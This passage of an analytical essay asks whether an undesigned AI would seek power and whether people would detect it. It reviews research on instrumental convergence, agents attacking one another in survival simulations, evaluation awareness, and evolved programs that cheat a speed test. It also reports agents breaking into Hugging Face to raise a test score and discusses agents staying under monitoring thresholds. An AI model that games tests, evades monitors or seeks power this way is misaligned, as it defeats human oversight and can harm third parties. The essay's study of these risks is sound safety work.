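The main objection to using these theorems as predictions is that no real process assigns values by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards. Nobody does this for an undesigned AI, but the process that forms it still favours some goals over others, as the maze agents' training favoured keys. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. If the robot values the cupboard most, it will enter the cupboard, however many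 shuffles of its values would have sent it to the hall.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If the cupboard led to 100 Dreamland rooms and the hall still had three, the robot's favourite of the 103 would be in Dreamland about 97 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning as before, nearly every robot would shut itself away forever. A defender of the theorems could reply that a clever robot would see that the 100 rooms were much alike and value them about equally, but if so, shuffling their values separately was a poor way to predict what it would do.

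An AI might not seize power even if power would help it reach its goal. More money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Anyone arguing that AI would take control from humanity would have to show that it lacked such scruples or had only weak ones. Thorstad doubts that language models are so single-minded. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

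That is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer and still act differently during a task. The month after Thorstad's paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a test score. They came nowhere near disempowering humanity, but most of the agents on the message board joined in despite any scruples they had.

A trained system might also not plan the way the theorems assume. Turner and colleagues' results cover perfect planners in finite environments. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the theory to learned behaviour, but what a system learns depends on what happened in training. If nobody switched off a maze agent during training, its score never depended on the off switch, so the agent would probably walk straight past it.

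### Eighteen runs with no task

Researchers can also leave a present-day model without a task and watch what it does. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tried this with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, running each three times. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied only when an agent asked something. They could not act on anything else. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent began each new cycle with what it had written in the earlier ones.

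In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, chose to study ant behaviour and designed a route-finding method in which simulated ants mark bad routes as well as good ones. It wrote a program to test the method but couldn't run it, so it worked through the code step by step and found four bugs. In four other runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One of these, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its notes.

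The agents in the remaining seven runs turned to philosophical questions about their own nature. Claude Opus 4.1 did this in all three of its runs, and GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six of theirs. Someone who guessed "project" for every run would have been right 7 times out of 18, compared with 14 times for guessing each model's most common pattern, though those patterns could be known only in hindsight.

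No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep going after its session ended. The o3 agent had a project and a program it couldn't run, but it didn't ask for the ability to run code, which would have helped it. This counts slightly against Omohundro's prediction, though the runs were short and nobody threatened to interfere with the projects. The July agents, which had a fixed test to pass, did take far more than they were given.

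Szeider doesn't claim to have found real self-awareness and thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for the patterns. The instructions may also have encouraged them. They described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore, so the exploring was hardly spontaneous. Human text can't easily explain the differences between models, since all six presumably learned from much of the same text. Those differences more likely come from the later training that gives each company's assistant its character.

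### Two copies of Claude

In 2025 a researcher at Anthropic set up open-ended conversations between copies of Claude and sorted them by topic and mood. He says in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that they all followed much the same course. The two copies began discussing consciousness and philosophy almost at once, then thanked each other more and more, and ended in something like spiritual bliss. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post, also reports this pattern in about 100 per cent of conversations between two copies of Claude 4. In its sample transcript, the copies say "Namaste" to each other and then write little except descriptions of silence.

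Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state in its report on Claude Opus 4. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. According to the passage quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, this attractor was strong and unexpected, and Anthropic hadn't deliberately trained the model to behave this way.

The conversations could end up there without either copy wanting to. Each copy responds to the other's last message, and both tend to be warm and reflective. If every message were 10 per cent more effusive than the one before it, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first (1.1²⁹ ≈ 15.9). Two people would probably get bored or hungry, or one would have to leave. In some conversations, the models discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude but came to a natural close before the spiritual stage.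 That fits a slow build-up better than a drive towards bliss, because an agent with such a drive would have had a reason to keep talking.

The words clearly come from people. People have written plenty about meditation and mysticism, and there would be no reason to expect "Namaste" from a model that hadn't learned from that writing. It is surprising, though, that the models so reliably ended up in the same small part of it.

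### A fight over energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language model agents in a simulated 30-by-30 grid without telling them to survive. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay put, and gained 50 by reaching an energy source. Agents could also share energy, attack others to take theirs, or use 150 units to reproduce. An agent that ran out of energy was permanently removed.

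In one experiment, agents running on GPT-4o-mini multiplied rapidly even though nobody had told them to reproduce. But they had to choose one of six actions each turn: reproducing, staying put, or moving in one of four directions. If an agent with plenty of energy had chosen at random, it would have reproduced about one turn in six.

The harshest test placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy source. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials, and each of the two Gemini models did so in half. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials, while GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared.

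Masumori and Ikegami took this as evidence of genuine survival instincts, which they think the models absorbed from human text, since it is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. But the researchers also gave the agents a strong hint by telling them that they would "die" without energy and that they could "attack and kill" others to get it. The results were similar when the researchers used milder wording for the attack. However, GPT-4.1 neither attacked nor shared when it was about to run out of energy, which is odd if human text gave every model a survival instinct.

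The researchers then added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but all its percentages are consistent with six per condition, in which case GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. If the sentence had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time.

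If the drop is real, it could have two explanations. The model may want to survive and have less reason to attack when its death is only part of a game. Or it may be continuing a story, and behave differently because the story has changed from a struggle for survival to a game. Researchers could test which is right by keeping the stakes the same and changing only the associations, for example by replacing "energy" and "die" with neutral words. Using milder words for "kill" is a small step in that direction.

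The researchers also told agents to fetch treasure from the north of the grid. GPT-4o followed the instruction in every trial when the route was safe, but in only a third when it crossed deadly poison. Masumori and Ikegami see this as self-preservation overriding the task. But an agent that dies on the way can't fetch the treasure, so turning back might have been a sensible judgement about the task. GPT-4.1 went into the poison every time and got about half as far north as it did on the safe route.

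All three experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and later models can plan over much longer tasks. The results so far can be explained without assuming that the models have a lasting drive. Most of what the researchers saw could come from assistants with particular characters responding to particular instructions.

### Predicting from an AI's origin

Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what a superintelligent AI will do: from what competent designers intended, from the human mind it was copied from, or from instrumental goals. An undesigned AI has no designers' intentions, but knowing how it arose can still help us predict what it will do.

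Predictions about self-copying programs are the safest. The programs that took over the soup in *Computational Life* did so by copying themselves, so such a program would almost certainly start by copying itself. Omohundro's chess robot would copy itself too, but to help it win at chess, and unlike a simple copier, it would stop if the copies made it lose games. A simple copier's behavior is almost no guide to what its descendants would do if they became intelligent.

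If an AI arose as a by-product of training, the best guess is that it will keep doing whatever training rewarded. For the maze agents, that guess would have been reliable only while keys were scarce. Such predictions become less reliable the more an AI's surroundings differ from those in training.

An AI that learned by imitating people will probably do what a character drawn from human writing would do in the situation it seems to be in. It might follow the many fictional accounts of an AI waking up, since no true ones exist. If it learned that someone was about to switch it off, it might plead, as the computer HAL does in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If it found itself running a lunar colony, it might play pranks like Heinlein's Mike. We can be fairly confident that such an AI would sound human and bring up familiar subjects. We can be less confident about what it would do, since a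 single added sentence may have been enough to make GPT-4o attack in few trials instead of most.

A network of programs that can't make joint decisions may have no first action, only the separate actions of its members. If a network does start to act as a group, people may be able to identify its first action only in hindsight, as with the note that started the July message board.

If we knew nothing about how an AI arose, we would have to predict its first actions from instrumental goals. Suppose someone thinks each of four things has a 70 per cent chance of being true: the AI has a lasting goal, it plans ahead, it knows people can switch it off, and it has no scruples strong enough to hold it back. If these are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. But training on long tasks might well produce the first three together. If they always came together,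 the chance would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. The 70 per cent is only an illustration, but someone could reason this way, accept most of Omohundro's argument, and still be much less certain than he was about the chess robot. Even if all four were true, Bostrom warns, we could predict that the AI would try to keep running, but not how.

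## Would people notice it?

Predicting what an AI will do first is only useful if somebody knows it exists. People may not be looking for an AI that nobody set out to build, and they could miss it. It might be too unlike us to recognise, it might form so gradually that there is no particular moment when it arrives, or it might hide.

### Turing's test and ELIZA

The best-known test for a thinking machine measures its resemblance to people. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. To do well, the machine has to hide its strengths as well as its weaknesses. In one of Turing's sample questions, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The answer comes after about thirty seconds and is 100 too low.

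Turing knew that a machine might fail his test because it thought very differently from a person. He called this a strong objection, but said it needn't trouble us if a machine could play the imitation game well. So he treated a pass as good evidence of thinking and a failure as showing very little.

A pass can mislead too, because people readily see minds where there are none. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA, whose most famous version imitated a psychotherapist. It used fixed rules to build replies from key words in the user's sentences. If a user typed that she was unhappy, it might ask how long she had been unhappy. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. The tendency to read understanding into a program's output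 is now called the ELIZA effect.

People can see human-like minds even in things that don't use words. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased and bullied one another.

In 2024 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a partner and then say whether it was a human or a program. The participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, 22 per cent, and real people 67 per cent. They were judging whether their partner was human, not whether it had a mind. But if people make that many mistakes about other people writing in English, they can hardly expect to do better with something that has never learned a language.

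We can be sure ELIZA didn't understand anyone because we can read its rules. Nobody can read a language model's weights that way, so it is much harder to tell when someone is overestimating the model.

### Minds in unfamiliar places

The biologist Michael Levin worries more about overlooking minds than about seeing them where there are none. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, call this oversight "mind-blindness". They define intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means, and they think it comes in degrees, with a trace in a thermostat and none in a lump of granite. To place something on this scale, they suggest testing which way of influencing it works best. Changing what a clock does requires changing its parts, but a dog responds to rewards, and a person may respond to an argument. They reject both the habit of always choosing the lowest plausible level and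 the habit of seeing spirits in everything.

Much of Levin and Resnik's evidence comes from living cells. When researchers put flatworms in a barium solution, the worms' heads disintegrated. The worms then grew new heads that could tolerate barium, after changing the activity of only a handful of genes. A 24-hour treatment started a frog's leg regrowing, and the growth continued for a year and a half. Levin and Resnik see it as a sign of a goal when an experimenter can start a process and leave the details to the cells. The frog's leg seems to be weak evidence of a goal, since a match can also start a forest fire that burns for weeks. The flatworms are a better example because they overcame an obstacle that their ancestors had probably never met.

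Zhang (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for something similar in software. Sorting algorithms are short programs that put a list of numbers in order, and programmers have studied them for decades. In this study, each number followed the sorting rule for itself, with no central program moving them. Some numbers were "damaged" so that they couldn't follow the rule. The list sometimes became less ordered for a while as other numbers moved around a damaged one. When the study combined numbers that followed one algorithm with numbers that followed another, they formed unexpected clusters.

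It is debatable whether this counts as even a very simple intelligence, since a ball can also roll round a stone if the slope leads that way. But the behaviour had gone unnoticed in some of the most familiar code in computing, because people had always run it with central control and reliable parts. Researchers who can miss that in a few lines of code could miss a good deal more in a network of a million programs.

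An earlier paper by Levin, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, argues that what a thing is made of and where it came from used to be good enough clues to whether it had a mind, but soon won't be. It also argues that no sharp line separates true thinking from "just physics". If so, whether a network has a mind may not be a yes-or-no question, and researchers would do better to ask what it can do and how flexibly.

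In *The Search for Internet Intelligence* (The Technium, 2011), the technology writer Kevin Kelly proposed searching the world's communications network for signs that it had a mind of its own, much as astronomers search the sky for signals from aliens. A lifelike signal would stand out in the sky because most of the sky produces only noise and simple repetition, but the internet is full of lifelike signals from people. To filter those out, a searcher would need to know how a non-human intelligence would differ from them, and Kelly admitted that nobody knew.

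He didn't expect to find a full mind, and thought the first signs might be more like insect behaviour. Like Zador and LeCun, he saw no reason why a machine without our evolutionary history would need a survival instinct, so he warned against relying on signs such as trying to acquire resources. An intelligent internet might not mind being turned off, or might even want it. Omohundro would disagree, but if Kelly is right about even some possible minds, a network that lets people unplug it could still be intelligent.

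Kelly asked sceptical readers what minimum evidence would convince them. It is a good question to answer before the search begins, because otherwise believers and sceptics could both interpret any finding to fit what they already thought. The search has become harder since 2011 because AI programs now add lifelike signals.

### When does a goal explain more than a mechanism?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to decide whether something has goals that doesn't depend on its resemblance to people. We can predict a falling stone from the laws of physics, which he called the physical stance. We can predict an alarm clock from what its makers designed it to do, though this doesn't help with an AI that nobody designed. Or we can take the intentional stance, where we treat a thing as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires give it reason to do. Dennett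 held that we are justified in crediting something with beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it. Saying that a Go program wants to win helps a great deal, but saying that a stone wants to reach the ground doesn't, because it doesn't explain the curve of the stone's path.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which reacts to each situation by a rule, or as an agent, which heads for a target and sometimes makes mistakes. They then work out how probable each description makes the observed behaviour, averaging over all the rules or targets they have allowed. If both descriptions were equally likely at the start:

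*P*(agent, given the behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Here *A* is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent, and *D* is the probability if it is a device.

In a small example, something takes ten steps along a line. If it is a device, it steps left or right with equal probability. If it is an agent, it has a target at one end of the line, equally likely to be either end, and 90 per cent of its steps are towards the target on average. For a device, every sequence of ten steps has the same probability, 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. For an agent, a sequence with nine steps to the right and one to the left has a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, if the target is on the right, and almost zero if it is on the left. The average of these two probabilities is about 0.019, which is about 20 times the figure for a device.

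| Ten steps | Probability for a device | Probability for an agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine right, one left | 0.00098 | 0.019 | Favours agent, 20 to 1 |
| Eight right, two left | 0.00098 | 0.0022 | Favours agent, 2 to 1 |
| Strict alternation | 0.00098 | 0.0000059 | Favours device, 165 to 1 |

If an observer starts with even odds that a moving thing has a goal, seeing it take nine steps to the right and one to the left raises the probability to about 95 per cent. If the observer starts out thinking that only one moving thing in a thousand has a goal, the same steps raise it to only 2 per cent.

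The bottom row shows a more serious problem, which is that the calculation can find only the goals its user thought to include. Alternation might have been the thing's goal, and it would have achieved that goal perfectly, yet the calculation gives odds of 165 to 1 in favour of a random device. If the tester adds alternating as a third possible target, as likely as either end and pursued just as reliably, the same ten steps give odds of about 66 to 1 in favour of an agent. But a fair tester would also add a device that simply reverses its last step, which would account for the steps as well as the goal does. To choose between them, someone would have to interfere, perhaps by blocking a step to see whether the thing made up for it.

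The same limitation affects the experiments that Orseau and colleagues ran, in which a triangle moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Their calculation classified a triangle that went straight to a balloon as an agent, along with one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would have been enough. It classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device, along with one that turned whenever it met a wall. But reaching a balloon was the only kind of goal they had allowed, so the calculation could not have identified avoiding walls as the last triangle's goal. Another triangle set off towards one balloon and then switched to a different one. The agent description fitted it best only when the calculation allowed the goal to change.

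*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing instead of with a mechanism. In its example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction based on the cheese gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with ln 0.5, or −0.69, for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the cheese predicts their movements equally well.

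Researchers can use this method without specifying an exact goal in advance. For example, they might suspect that a program recommending videos is trying to change viewers' tastes, but not know in which direction. The method can search for whichever goal concerning tastes best predicts the program's behaviour. But somebody still has to think of measuring tastes. If researchers had measured only how the maze agents dealt with chests, they could have missed the liking for keys. Measuring everything wouldn't solve the problem, because if the measurement includes a machine's own movements, any perfectly predictable machine gets the highest score, and even a clock would count as having the goal of ticking exactly as it does.

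MacDermott and colleagues also found that a goal becomes harder to detect when it is easier to achieve. They tested agents that had to reach a target area on a small grid while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the target area, reaching it became weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it. When they applied the method without specifying a goal, it still found strong evidence of one, but the goal it identified was narrower than the real one, because the agents always went to the nearest part of the area. Observers could similarly detect that an AI has a goal but be wrong about what the goal is.

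One result is more encouraging. If an AI can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, a goal for next week must also look like a goal for tomorrow, so observers wouldn't need to wait for a long plan to finish. But to calculate a score, they would have to run other behaviours in the same environment and compare the results. This is easy when the environment is a grid, but impossible when it is the whole internet.

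Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measurement can be objective. A mouse that goes towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and most of its steps would be the same in each case. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is a narrow test, since the program was given only raw weights and not internal activity, which is where OpenAI's researchers found the pattern linked to emergent misalignment.

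The other objection matters more for a mind spread over many programs. When two mice race for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first to do. The computation needed to work out their goals grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and nobody could do it exactly for hundreds of agents.

### An arrival without a date

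If a patchwork AGI formed from many narrower agents, there would be no single system for anyone to examine. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people may not recognise one immediately. They suggest looking for a network that routinely solves problems none of its members can solve alone, in a wide enough range of subjects to count as general intelligence. To follow its progress, they would measure:

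- the difficulty of the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete;
- how quickly new partnerships between agents produce new abilities;
- whether some agents are settling into a stable core that exchanges large amounts of information.

To tell whether a group can do something its members can't, researchers would have to test the members separately, and even then luck could mislead them. Suppose an agent solves a problem in one attempt out of ten. If ten such agents try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The group then looks far more capable than any member, although its members haven't cooperated. A fair comparison would give a single agent ten attempts too. Researchers also couldn't test every possible group, since twenty agents can form more than a million, so they would have to watch which groups formed and test those.

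To detect a core, they would also need a record of which agents communicate and how much. A company can keep one for its own agents, but a patchwork might include agents from fifty companies. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent a permanent identity, linked to a legal owner, and keeping logs that nobody can alter. Even so, if an owner deletes an agent and starts a copy with the same notes a minute later, a record that lists the copy as a new agent could miss a core that has lasted for months.

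Fixed alarms have a weakness too. If agents learned that 1,000 messages an hour would trigger an investigation, they might send only 990. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the alarms to be secret and to change over time. They also suggest watching trends as well as thresholds, since a patchwork may grow continuously. Suppose a network can do 30 of 50 kinds of work as well as people can, and adds one a month. It will reach general intelligence in ten months if the threshold is 40 kinds, or in fifteen if it is 45, and nothing special needs to happen at either point.

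These proposals assume a marketplace built for monitoring, but a patchwork could form elsewhere. Monitoring should also have been easier for OpenAI in July 2026 than it would be in any marketplace, where agents are meant to talk to one another all day. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone, so any conversation between them was a warning. The company still took days to realise that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face.

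### Hiding from observers

An AI that hid on purpose would need a goal that discovery could threaten and a model of its observers, including what they can see and what would alarm them. It would also have to become good at hiding before a mistake gave it away. A toddler who stands behind a curtain with her feet showing wants to hide but doesn't realize that other people can see her feet. An AI that improved gradually would probably go through a similar stage of hiding badly, but one that improved a lot between two inspections might not.

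How long an AI could stay hidden would also depend on its observers. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance each day of making a revealing mistake. If its observers notice every such mistake, its chance of staying hidden for a year is 0.99³⁶⁵, or less than 3 per cent. If they notice only one in ten, its chance is about 69 per cent.

Language models already have part of what they would need, because they can often tell when people are testing them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes early cases. While searching a long text for a piece of information, Claude 3 Opus remarked without prompting that this might be a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recognise tests of whether it behaved as its makers intended, and often worked out their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models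 were better at recognising tests.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this ability inside six models that anyone can download. Using 16 pairs of prompts, they found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated conversations with real users from conversations with evaluators. They then used that direction to tell published test questions from real users' messages. Given one of each, it would identify the test question more than 70 per cent of the time at the best layer of every model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that the model suspected a test.

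Part of that result may come from differences in subject or style, which a model could use to separate test questions from ordinary chat without any idea of what a test is. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity of four of the models in the direction associated with tests, the models generally talked more about being tested, so the direction does seem related to the idea of a test. In two models examined at successive stages of training, the distinction was already there after pretraining, which isn't very surprising because human writing is full of exam questions. It became clearer with later training.

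A model may recognise a test without hiding how it would otherwise behave, just as a student may give the same answers in an exam as she would at home. In the six models, no more than one answer in 500 showed signs that the model was deliberately adapting its behaviour to a test. But that figure comes from another AI reading the answers, which couldn't detect an adaptation that left no trace in the words. Whether a model mentioned a test on a particular question also had little to do with how test-like the question looked in its internal activity, so its answers are a poor guide to what it has recognised.

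Test results can be hard to interpret even when a model hides nothing. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on an advanced model because the model's output referred to the testing so often that the results were unreliable.

Selection can also make programs with no goal and no model of anyone do something that looks like hiding. Joel Lehman and colleagues included an example in their 2018 collection of surprises from digital evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. The population's copying speed levelled off, then began to rise again. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the programs had evolved to stop copying whenever they received those inputs.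 He noticed only because he was already measuring their speed in the main population.

He then gave the test the same random inputs as the ordinary environment. The programs evolved to use these inputs like a coin toss to determine whether they did the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that did them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and those that passed went on to copy faster.
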